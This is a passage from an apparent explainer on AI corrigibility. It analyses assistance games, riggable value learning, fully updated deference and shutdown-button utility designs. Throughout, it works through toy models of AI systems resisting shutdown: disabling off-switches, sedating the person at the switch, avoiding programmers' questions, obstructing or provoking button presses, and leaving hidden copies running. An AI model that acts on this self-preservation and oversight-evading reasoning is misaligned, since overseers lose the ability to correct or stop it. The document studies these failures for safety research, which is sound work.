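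Giving the machine a reward of 100 for shutting down doesn't help, because working machines then shut themselves down too and the human gets 0. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which works if the detour lowers the machine's reward by 0.01 but fails if the detour raises it by 0.01.

### The broken premise

The human in these games knows θ and can give perfect orders. Theorem 1 assumes that the machine's beliefs about the value of its action are correct, and that assumption fails here. In Carey's version, the machine must have the correct posterior over θ, given what it has seen. A faulty machine believes that $U$, the value of acting rather than shutting down, is 2 or 54, when it is really 2 or −50. Like the two-drug agent, it gives no probability to a negative $U$, so it has no positive incentive to defer. Further orders don't make its beliefs more accurate.

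Carey chose numbers for which the human loses on average. If the chance of a sign error were below about 5.9%, the human would gain on average even without an override, but the faulty machines would still ignore the order to stop. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problem, and that a mistake in how heavily the machine discounts later rewards could cause related ones.

Adam Gleave, commenting under *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. As far as Gleave knows, the researchers who proposed assistance games never believed they had solved this case, but he still considers it a real problem. A robot convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream might hear a request for chocolate and decide the owner is embarrassed about their plain tastes.

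Gleave is right that no design survives every possible bug, and Carey agrees that some part of the machine has to work, but they disagree about how much. An off-switch is meant for cases where everything else has gone wrong, so Carey thinks it shouldn't depend on a flawless prior, reward function and way of classifying actions. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the machine and is simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The machine should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore this module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of its other programming is wrong. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, but the paper doesn't construct one.

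### Adding another layer of uncertainty

The agent could also be uncertain about whether its learning rule is right. Suppose the drug agent thinks it equally likely that people who want to be left alone protest 90% of the time and that they protest 10% of the time. After two protests, it gives "leave people alone" a probability of about 27% and carries on. After a third, the probability rises to about 46% and it shuts itself down. It does so only one protest later than an agent with the correct figure would, so the added uncertainty helps somewhat.

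It worked because the correct figure was one of the two options. In general, an agent that is unsure between several learning rules combines them like this:

$$P(U \mid h) = \sum_i P(\text{rule } i \mid h)\,P_i(U \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is everything the agent has observed, and $P_i(U \mid h)$ is the probability that rule $i$ assigns to the utility function $U$ given $h$. The result is a probability for each utility function given the evidence, just as a single learning rule would produce. So the two-layer agent is an ordinary uncertain agent with a more complicated rule. The programmers still had to choose which rules to include, how probable each one was at the start, and how evidence changes those probabilities.

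If every rule on the list omits "leave people alone", the combination omits it too. If the programmers then try to add a better rule, the agent judges the change by its existing combination and resists if the change looks harmful by that standard. A third layer would have the same weakness, because the top layer is always fixed. Mistakes in the top layer might be rarer or milder than those below, which would be an improvement, but the programmers still couldn't rely on being able to correct them.

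### A prior broad enough for everything

A more ambitious reply is to have the agent give some probability to every utility function that a computer program can compute, and more to those that shorter programs can compute. These would include the true human utility function, assuming it exists and is computable.

Carey points out that exact Bayesian reasoning about every possible world and every possible value function is intractable, so designers will have to use shortcuts. The shortcuts would have to be free of bugs and misunderstandings, and still leave the agent able to learn whatever turns out to matter in any future situation where its values might differ from people's. An agent designed to have a broad prior can therefore end up with a narrow one when it is implemented.

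The Minecraft assistant described earlier handled a vast number of possible goals, so a long list isn't unworkable in itself. But every goal on that list was something to build. *AssistanceZero* also notes that solving an assistance game requires a model that predicts how a human will respond to the AI's actions, and a long list of goals doesn't provide one.

That model of the human is a problem even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function $R$, meaning what the person wants, and a planner $p$, meaning whatever turns wants into actions, biases included. The agent sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. Now define a perverse planner, $-p$, that does for any reward function what $p$ would do for its opposite. Then

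$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Someone who always refuses opiates may dislike them and act sensibly, or may crave them and reliably do the opposite of what they want. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the person for longer won't show which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the perverse account, because flipping two signs barely lengthens the description. Some absurd accounts are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and just follows a fixed set of habits. Their argument is partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language, but they think it holds for any reasonable language.

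The agent can't avoid this problem by choosing a cautious policy, either. A theorem from earlier work shows that if no reward function can be ruled out, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function.

The programmers therefore have to add assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. They see some hope because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions and that designers might be able to write them down. But the assumptions then become part of the learning rule, and they can be wrong.

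If a robot is even slightly wrong about how people choose their actions, a person can be left unable to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and a person and then a robot will each add one. The person wants both new blocks beside the stack, but the robot thinks they may want one beside it and one on top.

The person puts a block beside the stack. The robot assumes that people choose their moves as if they were working alone, so it expects someone who wants the first shape always to make this move, and someone who wants the other shape to make it half the time. The move therefore only doubles the odds in favour of the first shape. If the robot began 75% sure of the other, wrong shape, it is still 60% sure, so it puts its block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have become certain of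 the wrong shape and completed it by adding a block at the side. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person cannot stop it from building that shape.

The right shape was already on the robot's list. A robot that expects people to choose informative moves, and assumes the person is fully rational, would read a block at the side as a request for the right shape, however confident it had been in the other one. In this case, the researchers solved the problem by supplying a better model of the human.

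### Missing features and how to detect them

Milli and colleagues simulated robots that received a series of orders, and found that it was safer to give a robot too many features to track than too few. Features are measurable properties of an action, and the human's preferences consist of a weight for each one. Robots that tracked extra features the human didn't care about were more obedient than a robot with the correct list, and eventually did just as well for the human. Robots that lacked features the human did care about were less obedient than they should have been, and in some cases the human would have been better off with a robot that followed every order.

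This kind of robot follows an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best choice. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions whose scores on two features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The last action is best if the sum of the two weights is positive, and the first is best if it is negative. The middle action never beats both of the others, so the robot won't take it even when ordered to.

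To extend the example, suppose the middle action is "do nothing" and the other two both damage the carpet. A human who cares about the carpet has a good reason to order the robot to do nothing. A robot that doesn't track carpet damage can't explain the order. If it had a third feature for carpet damage, it could, and it might obey. Adding an irrelevant feature has a similar effect because it gives the robot another possible explanation for an order it would otherwise dismiss.

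So designers who are unsure which features matter should include extra ones. A broad hypothesis space can help even when it is incomplete, but only if one of the extra features is what the humans are worried about.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten rounds in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether the preferences that best explain that order alone would have led it to choose the action it was told to take. With a complete list, the two actions should nearly always match. If they differ too often, the robot concludes that its list is incomplete and keeps obeying permanently. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

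Carey replies that the check relies on other parts of the robot's model, which may also be broken. For example, a human might repeatedly choose a good action, $a^+$, over a bad one, $a^-$. A programming error could make the robot represent both as a single action, $a$, and do $a^-$ whenever it decides to do $a$. During the trial period, it would see the human do $a$ every time, as it predicted, and so pass the check. It would then do $a^-$ repeatedly, with no limit to the losses. If $a^+$ is the act of shutting down, the robot would ignore every shutdown order from then on.

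The drug agent could fail similarly if its programmers had recorded "turn yourself off" and "give me the other drug" as the same request. The check is still worth having, because missing features are probably a common mistake. But each check covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for, and Carey argues that a machine remains incorrigible with respect to the rest.

### Agents that influence what they learn

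So far the agent has applied a faulty rule to whatever people did. Some learning rules also give it a reason to interfere with the evidence. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper, gives an example in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). He imagines an agent that is unsure whether it should value baking cakes or killing people, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or kill three people. It can also ask its programmers which value is right, and it will believe whatever they tell it.

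If the agent doesn't ask the programmers, it kills three people, because that has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 for making a cake. If it can't predict their answer, asking is better, because it has an even chance of hearing "cake" and scoring 1 or hearing "death" and scoring 3, which averages 2. But if it has worked out from earlier conversations that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because its learning rule keeps the two goals at 50/50 unless it asks. So it doesn't ask, and kills three people even though it knows the programmers would have said "cake".

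The flaw is that the agent can predict which way its values will move and has not already moved them. Ordinary beliefs don't behave like this. Somebody who is sure that tomorrow's weather report will convince them of rain should already expect rain. Armstrong's remedy is to require the same of values:

$$E[P(C(u) \mid h, a)] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

$C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function, $a$ is any action open to the agent, and $h$ is any fact. The left side is the probability that the agent expects to give $u$ later if it takes the action, and the right side is the probability it gives $u$ now. If the two are equal, no action can shift the agent's values in a way it can predict. Asking can still change its mind, as long as the possible changes average to zero when weighted by the probability of each answer. An agent that meets this condition and knows that the answer will be "cake"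 already values only cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

The condition has to hold given any fact $h$, because otherwise an agent could exploit a link between facts and values. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and expects the programmers to tell it that the right goal is whichever is harder. Hearing this wouldn't make either goal more likely overall, but it would reduce the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1. Without the extra requirement, the agent would therefore avoid the conversation.

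Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed the idea for agents that learn their goal while acting on it. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of whichever parent it asks first. Success as a banker brings a reward of 10 and success as a doctor brings 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it asks the mother. It would do so even if asking her carried a penalty of 1, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. The penalty applies to bankers and doctors alike, so the child gives up reward under both goals to pick the easier one.

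Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the goal it should expect to end up with, as they can here. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals what both think. Being uninfluenceable is a stricter standard than not being riggable.

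A chess example shows why the stricter standard matters. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process isn't riggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

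The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one, and each step lowered the score by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", an agent with the riggable rule learned to avoid them and go straight to the money. It scored 4.9 under its own rule and −0.1 under the correct goal. When the mother would say "banker", the agent walked over to ask her, even though the outcome was already certain, because its rule gave it full credit for banking only after it had asked.

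The proposed repair is to define the goal by something the agent can't influence. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write the note itself. It would gain nothing by doing this if its goal were instead to maximise the reward that somebody would have written had nobody switched the agent on, because its own note is no evidence of what that person would have written. In the experiments, agents with a rule of this kind went straight to the correct square whenever they already knew what the mother would say.

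This would remove the drug agent's incentive to sedate people before asking whether they want drugs. The goal would be whatever they would have asked for if the agent had never existed, and sedating them now can't change that. But it also limits what the programmers can do. If they later realise they defined "asked for" badly, the agent would treat their objection only as evidence about what people would have said under the bad definition.

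Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They write that a learning process which humans can modify while it is running "will almost certainly be riggable". If programmers can still edit the rule, the agent has a reason to influence their edits. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designers must settle a great deal rigorously in advance and get the rule right from the start. The paper leaves to further research whether a process could be almost unriggable but still easy to specify and change.

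## Whether learning removes the reason to defer

An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it, because they know something it doesn't. Once it has learned what they know, it no longer has that reason. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes this difficulty. An agent is "fully updated" when it has considered all the evidence it can reasonably get.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in the off-switch game. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent may stop deferring if it can get the same information elsewhere. A capable AI usually could, by watching people, reading what they have written, or asking them.

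### Six policies

Arbital's argument starts with an AI that assigns a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$. No single outcome is close to the best under all three, so the AI needs to know which one is correct. It also believes that people's behaviour depends on which one is correct. If it is $U_2$, for example, people left to themselves will pursue their own goals, and the results will be fairly good under $U_2$.

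The AI comes to favour $U_1$ and starts acting on it. When its programmers then walk towards the shutdown button, the AI concludes that $U_1$ is wrong, which leaves $U_2$ and $U_3$ at 50% each. Arbital lists five policies it could now follow. The scores below are illustrative, with 1 being the best the AI could do if it knew the correct function.

| Policy | Score if $U_2$ is correct | Score if $U_3$ is correct | Expected score |
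|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep pursuing $U_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Switch to $U_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3. Switch to $U_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4. Pursue the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5. Shut down and leave the rest to people | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Shutting down wins. In general, it wins whenever

$$0.5\,U_2(m) + 0.5\,U_3(m) \;<\; 0.5\,U_2(v_2) + 0.5\,U_3(v_3)$$

Here $m$ is the outcome of policy 4, $v_2$ is the outcome people would bring about if $U_2$ were correct, and $v_3$ is the outcome they would bring about if $U_3$ were. People can satisfy this condition even if they are much less capable than the AI, because they pursue the correct utility function while the AI has to hedge.

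The case for shutdown usually gets stronger as the AI considers more possibilities. If it had 100 equally likely candidate utility functions that each called for a completely different outcome, its best guess would score 0.01 on average, and people would only need to beat that for shutdown to be the better choice. But if $U_2$ counts paperclips and $U_3$ counts staples, a universe filled half with each would probably score better on average than anything people would plausibly do, so the AI would not shut down.

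Arbital then adds policy 6, in which the AI avoids being shut down, gathers as much evidence as it can, and only then acts on it. If resisting shutdown lowers the score by $c$, this policy scores $1 - c$ whichever function is correct. The AI therefore resists if $c$ is less than 0.4.

Having more candidates no longer helps, because an AI that can learn doesn't have to hedge. Seven yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one candidate out of 100 if each answer halves the list.

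The score of 0.6 may be too low, since people who shut down one AI could use another, perhaps a corrected version of the same one. If they would reach 0.95 with the replacement, resisting would be worthwhile only if it lowered the score by less than 0.05. But the first AI would judge its replacement by $U_2$ and $U_3$. If the programmers gave the new version a goal outside that list, the old version might expect it to score very badly.

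### Resisting before it has learned anything

The AI has a reason to resist as soon as the programmers approach the button, even though it doesn't yet know what it will learn. It expects to score $1 - c$ whether $U_2$ or $U_3$ is correct, so it will later judge that staying on was better.

Arbital supports this step with the previous section's principle that a consistent reasoner can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If we can predict that an AI will want to run things without human interference once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently advanced AI can predict this too, so it will already behave that way.

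Let $T$ be the utility function the AI would act on once fully updated. According to Arbital, a sufficiently intelligent AI with utility uncertainty will accept or resist shutdown just as it would if $T$ had been its fixed goal from the start. If $T$ is far from what people want, the uncertain AI has the same reasons to resist as the coffee robot.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the problem. An AI might work out where its learning would end up and then "ignore the frantically waving humans" who are trying to tell it that the learning process contains a mistake. The supplement treats a button press as one more yes-or-no answer for the AI to learn from, and its authors wish they had named the shutdown problem "something like the 'preference-learning problem'".

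A weaker AI might behave quite differently, because it might not foresee what it will learn, might need people's help to learn it, or might find resistance too difficult. In the example above, an AI that subtracts 0.5 for the difficulty of resisting shuts down when asked. If it later becomes more capable and subtracts only 0.3, it resists, although nobody has changed its goal or its learning rule. Good behaviour in an early system is therefore weak evidence that a later one will behave well.

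### Trying to keep the AI in doubt

Designers could try to make the AI believe that it can't find out whether $U_2$ or $U_3$ is correct. Policy 6 would then be no better than policy 4, and shutting down would again score highest, at 0.6.

Arbital objects that if handing over to people is useful, the AI can learn from what they do. If shutting down scores 0.6 because people would do one thing when $U_2$ is correct and another when $U_3$ is correct, the AI can learn which is correct by watching them. If they would instead do the same thing in both cases and it would score 0.6 in both, the AI could do that itself, or probably something better. Policy 4 would then score at least 0.6, and the AI would have no reason to hand over to people.

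This argument could have a gap if people's behaviour revealed the answer only after the AI had shut down. But the AI might then only pretend to shut down. Arbital mentions, in a note on a different point, that an AI could leave a hidden copy running elsewhere while its original hardware was switched off.

The AI could also have doubts that no observation could ever settle. Since people's behaviour would then tell it nothing about the correct function, it would have no reason to defer to them. At some point it would conclude that it had learned all it could, and from then on it would act as if it had the single fixed goal

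$$U_\Delta = \sum_i P(i)\,U_i$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability it still gives to candidate $i$. The household robot in the opening section did the same when it had no way to learn more.

A forum post, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, suggests that people who expect an uncertain agent to be cautious are really thinking of an agent that expects to learn more. The post measures this as

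$$E\left[D_{KL}(P_{t+m}\,\|\,P_t)\right]$$

Here $P_t$ is the agent's current probabilities, $P_{t+m}$ is its probabilities after $m$ more steps, and $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Before it tries opiates, the two-drug agent gives each drug a 50% chance of being the right one. It expects to gain about 0.12 bits from seeing whether people protest, and it would gain a full bit from learning which drug is right. If its expected gain were zero, it would be just as uncertain but would have no reason to wait. According to the post, the information an agent expects to gain from its own course of action falls to zero fairly quickly.

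### The drug agent learns first

Suppose the drug agent has this option too. It gives "leave people alone" a probability of 10% and is considering stimulants, and all values are again relative to shutdown. Deferring to people who decide wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ is worth $67.5 - 78.5\varepsilon$. Disabling the switch instead lowers the value by $c$, but the agent can then find out which candidate is true and choose between giving stimulants and shutting itself down. It would make the same choice as a person who never errs, so this option is worth $67.5 - c$.

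Learning first is therefore better whenever $c$ is less than $78.5\varepsilon$:

| How often people err | Value of deferring | Agent learns first if resisting costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5 | 0 |
| 1% | 66.7 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 63.6 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 59.7 | 7.9 |

If people never err, the agent gains nothing by resisting. This agrees with Theorem 1, under which a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human. In Arbital's example, policy 6 beats shutdown because the programmers are making a mistake by the AI's own standards. They have correctly noticed that $U_1$ is wrong, but they are about to settle for 0.6 when the AI could learn the right function and deliver nearly 1.

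In earlier sections, disabling the switch lowered the drug agent's payoff by 5. With that loss, the agent will learn first if it expects people to err more than about 6.4% of the time. If it couldn't learn and had to act on its best guess, it would bypass people only if it expected them to err more than about 20% of the time.

Learning also weakens a safeguard described earlier. When the agent couldn't learn, a higher starting probability for "leave people alone" made it tolerate a much higher rate of human error before overriding anyone. When it can learn first, with a penalty of 5, raising that probability from 1% to 20% slightly lowers the error rate it will tolerate, from 6.6% to 6.1%. The agent no longer needs people to protect it from a bad guess, so all that matters is how often they would decide wrongly.

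These figures assume that the agent's own research is perfect. If it would still choose wrongly with probability δ after learning, it gains $78.5(\varepsilon - \delta) - c$ by resisting. It therefore resists if it considers its own research sufficiently more reliable than people's decisions.

If people want to be left alone, this agent learns this and shuts itself down. The original agent, which assigns that possibility zero probability, becomes more determined to give people drugs. After the first protest, it would accept any loss below 75 to stay on, and once it knows which drug is right, it would accept any loss below 90.

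### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

In October 2022, Scott Alexander set out Arbital's argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* on Astral Codex Ten and published replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. His example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While it is unsure of the colour, people can argue that it should let them switch it off, since whatever they build afterwards will at least be the right colour. Once it asks and they tell it the colour is red, it no longer needs them.

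Russell objects that this AI is completely certain of a very bad goal. That could happen only if its designers had given it a prior that people want paperclips in one of three colours, with zero probability on every other possibility. The example would then be just another case of an AI with a fixed goal that doesn't want to be switched off. Russell proposes a machine that starts with a weak prior and gradually converges on what people want. As long as it might learn more, it will act cautiously, ask for permission and keep observing.

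Yudkowsky replies that the AI can stop exploring before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, or when the evidence is worth less than the utility lost in finding it. Suppose the drug agent assigns only a small probability $q$ to "leave people alone", and one last investigation would settle the matter but lose 1 unit of utility. The investigation would save 110 units if that candidate were true, so it is worth $110q$. Once $q$ falls below about 0.9%, the agent skips the investigation and gives people stimulants while still uncertain.

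An AI with a long future would rarely stop asking questions just to save time. If it expected to operate for a billion years, spending a thousand years on one more question would take only a millionth of its time. Yudkowsky's point is more worrying if the AI has asked every question that its learning rule treats as relevant, but the rule cannot lead it to the answer.

Russell also questions the assumption that the AI can safely keep observing. In the off-switch game, a robot considering any action does best to announce it and let the human decide, unless it already knows what the human will say. Under policy 6, that action is "do nothing, keep observing". Even this might do harm, for instance if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Russell says that Yudkowsky's argument fails as soon as the action is "anything other than absolutely guaranteed to be harmless".

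That conclusion is too strong if people can make mistakes. Suppose staying on to observe is usually worth 0.4 more than shutdown, as it would be in the table of policies if resisting carried no penalty, but has a 1% chance of doing harm and being worth 1 less. The AI then prefers to let people decide only if it expects them to err less than about 2.5% of the time. Possible harm gives the AI a reason to ask, as Russell argues, but a rather weak one, and the AI has to weigh it against the chance that people will stop it needlessly.

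They also disagree about how much designers achieve by writing a rule for learning human values instead of writing down the values themselves. Alexander had suggested that this only moves the difficulty up a level, because somebody still has to get the rule right first time. Russell compares the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody could do this in their head, but a programmer can write a square-root algorithm and prove it correct, and nobody would say that this only postpones the problem. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of human preferences. But an AI with a perfect rule still wouldn't let anyone edit it, and if the programmers had left out a line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it.

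### How close is close enough

Alexander doesn't try to settle the dispute, but thinks Yudkowsky's points hold if the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct, and Russell's hold otherwise. In Arbital's terms, the question is how close $T$, the goal the AI ends up with, is to what people want.

Russell thinks it would be acceptable for the prior to leave out the true human utility function, $U^*$, if it included a close approximation. If that approximation, $U'$, differed from $U^*$ by 0.1%, he thinks people would still get at least 99.9% of what they would have got under $U^*$, which is probably far more than they could manage without help.

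A short calculation bears this out, provided that the two functions are close everywhere. Score every outcome between 0 and 1, and suppose that $U'$ and $U^*$ never differ by more than $d$. Let $x'$ be the outcome that $U'$ ranks highest and $x^*$ the one that $U^*$ ranks highest. Then

$$U^*(x') \;\ge\; U'(x') - d \;\ge\; U'(x^*) - d \;\ge\; U^*(x^*) - 2d$$

With $d$ at 0.001, people lose at most 0.002.

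The condition has to hold for every outcome the AI could bring about, including ones that nobody has imagined. A learned function might agree with people on 99.9% of the choices they face and still be badly wrong about an outcome that has never come up. A powerful AI searches for the highest-scoring outcome available, so it is likely to find an error that makes a bad outcome score well. The satisfaction agent would agree with people about most meals, holidays and jobs, but disagree about whether they should be drugged.

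Yudkowsky expects errors of this kind from any learning rule that anyone currently knows how to state, and thinks that maximising the resulting function would destroy everything people value. The Arbital article similarly reported in 2017 that every formal proposal so far had been "immediately shot down". Neither the article nor Yudkowsky's replies prove that every such rule must fail, and Russell doesn't show that any particular rule succeeds.

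Arbital lists some differences between the AI's goal and people's goals that might not lead to conflict. The AI and people might agree on the best outcome and differ only about second-best ones. The AI might have a limited task that leaves most of the world alone. It might expect the result to be good enough that people wouldn't object, or it might expect to lose more by fighting them than by accepting a slightly worse result.

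Some defenders of utility uncertainty go further and deny that learning creates a separate problem. They point out that Arbital's example is a case of misspecification, the subject of the previous section, because people's true utility function isn't among the AI's three candidates. If it were, they argue, the AI would refuse to shut down only when it believed that refusing was better for people, and people should be glad it refused unless that belief was mistaken. More capable AIs should make fewer such mistakes, provided competition doesn't lead developers to select systems for getting things done and neglect whether their beliefs are accurate. On this view, the problem is misspecification and competitive pressure, and researchers should work on those directly.

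This correctly identifies where the danger comes from, but it takes away what many people wanted from corrigibility, which was the ability to stop and repair an AI. They wanted this because they doubted that anybody could write a learning rule that gives the right answer once all the evidence is in. If the AI accepts correction only when its rule is already good enough, they still have to write such a rule, even with utility uncertainty. Calling the remaining danger "misspecification" doesn't reduce it, and greater intelligence wouldn't correct an error in the AI's own standards, just as it wouldn't for the satisfaction agent.

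Utility uncertainty could still be useful for a while, because full updating may be a long way off and an AI with much left to learn from people has reason to consult them. Researchers could use that time to improve the learning rule, but they would have to install each improvement before the AI became able and willing to prevent it.

### If the learning rule is right

An AI that has learned what people really want, as its designers intended, might still refuse to shut down. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* considers this acceptable and calls such an AI "aligned but not corrigible".

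Yudkowsky doesn't disagree. In the exchange with Russell, he calls a machine with a perfect learning rule "an aligned Sovereign", meaning one that acts on its own judgement and gets things right. Arbital adds that designers could tell such an AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. They wouldn't have to program it to be careful, because they could tell it true facts, such as that the universe is fragile and that the AI would do much better by waiting another month before trying anything big.

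The AI might also have good reason to obey. If people care about being able to stop machines even when stopping them is a mistake, the correct utility function includes that preference. An AI that had learned this function would shut down on request unless the harm from doing so was greater than the value people place on being obeyed.

The difficulty is knowing whether the rule is right. An AI with a good rule and an AI with a bad one may both refuse to shut down and sincerely explain that they understand human preferences better than the person at the switch. Suppose an AI that resists scores 1 if its rule is good and −10 if its rule is bad, while switching it off scores 0.6. Designers should then prefer an AI they can switch off unless they are more than about 96% sure that its rule is good.

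### Doubt that survives the evidence

An AI's programmers might decide to shut it down because they think it will reach the wrong conclusion no matter how much it learns. If the AI could reason this way about itself, it would accept shutdown for the same reason.

Thorstad thinks that a request to shut down could have this effect because it is credible evidence that something terrible might happen if the machine carries on, especially if people can express how worried they are. In the earlier example, staying on to learn is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0.6. If resisting lowers the value of staying on by 0.1 and a catastrophe is worth −100, an AI would shut down if it thought the chance of catastrophe was more than about 0.3%. Thorstad adds that anyone who expects AIs to resist even emphatic requests has to defend the assumption that AIs will be badly confused about human preferences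 or largely unconcerned with them.

The AI in this calculation has reason to accept shutdown only if it believes the danger will remain after it has learned all it can. Otherwise it can stop what it was doing, stay switched on, find out what worried people, and avoid it. According to Arbital, this is the fundamental obstacle. If people move towards the button and this is evidence that the AI's reasoning has gone wrong, the AI can use that evidence to correct its reasoning, which it will then trust.

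Arbital suggests one possible starting point, a decision theory puzzle called Death in Damascus. You must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you will die if you choose the wrong city. Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, has told you that whichever city you choose will be the wrong one. As soon as you decide on Aleppo, you have reason to think you should stay in Damascus, and if you then decide to stay, you have reason to think you should flee.

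A corrigible AI would similarly need to believe that any conclusion it reached by learning about its goal would be wrong, even after it had allowed for this warning. The only exception would be the decision to shut down. Some non-standard decision theories can represent Death in Damascus well, but according to Arbital, it is unclear whether any of them leads to reasoning that designers could adapt.

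*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares a corrigible AI to a rule utilitarian, who follows the rules that generally produce the best results. A rule utilitarian who fully trusted their own judgement would do better to break a rule whenever breaking it had better consequences. To keep following the rules, they must never become fully confident in certain parts of their own reasoning, even though they have to become confident about many other things. A corrigible AI would need the same lasting doubt about its own possible flaws. This doubt is easy to build into a toy model by fixing a few abstract beliefs so that no evidence can change them. According to the essay, it would probably be much harder to build into a realistic AI, which has to learn about the world and correct faults in its own thinking without ever reasoning its way out of that doubt.

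## Designs that do not rest on uncertainty

Because lasting doubt is hard to build into an agent, some researchers have looked for designs that make an agent accept shutdown whatever it believes about its goal. The two-drug agent is a demanding test of such designs because no evidence can persuade it that drugging people is wrong. After the first protest, it values stimulants at 85 and shutdown at 10, and disabling the off-switch lowers its score by 5.

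### Penalties for resisting

Suppose the programmers subtract 100 points if the agent disables its off-switch. Disabling it would leave the agent with −20, so the agent does not disable the switch when people reach for it. But staying on is still worth 75 points more than shutting down, so the agent gains from any other way of staying on that lowers its score by less than 75. If it can sedate the person at the switch and lose only 5 points, it ends up with 80. Penalising sedation too would fail in the same way as the successive bans on drugs described earlier. A hard-coded override like the one in Carey's games has a similar weakness, because the agent can avoid the situation in which the override works.

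Soares and colleagues object to an agent searching for such loopholes, even if it never finds any. They consider it a mistake to write software that looks for ways around its programmers' controls, because the search will harm the programmers if it succeeds.

A single penalty for every kind of resistance would spare the programmers from listing the methods. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, doubts that anyone could be confident of having trained an AI system to have an aversion that strong and that general. "Manipulating the button" is a complicated idea, and nobody can yet reliably predict or explain what trained systems do. For example, if the drug agent cheers up a programmer who was about to press the switch, it may be manipulating them or doing its job. Which of these it is doing depends on what people want, and the agent is already wrong about that.

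Rewarding an agent for accepting shutdown can lead it to seek out shutdown requests. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes an agent on a grid that must cross a square where it may receive a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid blocks such requests. If the designers penalise refusal, the agent first detours to press the button. If they reward acceptance, it loops back over the square to trigger more requests. A reward for shutting down therefore has to be the right size.

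### Two payoffs and a button

Soares and colleagues work out the right size in a model with three steps. The agent acts, people either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its utility function has one part for each case:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

$U_N$ is the programmers' first attempt at a goal, here human satisfaction. $U_S$ equals $c$ if the agent shuts down and is lower if it doesn't. Once the shutdown button is pressed, satisfaction no longer counts, so the agent shuts down. The difficulty comes before the press, when the agent compares $U_N$ with $U_S$ and may try to influence which one applies.

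Suppose the drug agent expects a 50% chance that people will press the button. It can leave the button alone, obstruct it (cutting the chance to 10%), or alarm people (raising the chance to 90%). Obstructing the button or alarming people would each lower satisfaction from 85 to 80 if nobody presses.

| Payoff for shutting down, $c$ | Leave the button alone | Obstruct it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
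| 10 | 47.5 | 73 | 17 |
| 80 | 82.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 120 | 102.5 | 84 | 116 |

Theorem 1 in the 2015 paper covers any action that makes a press less likely at some loss under $U_N$. If $c$ is low enough, the agent prefers this action to leaving the button alone. The proof shows that it does so whenever

$$c < v - \frac{p\,\chi}{\delta}$$

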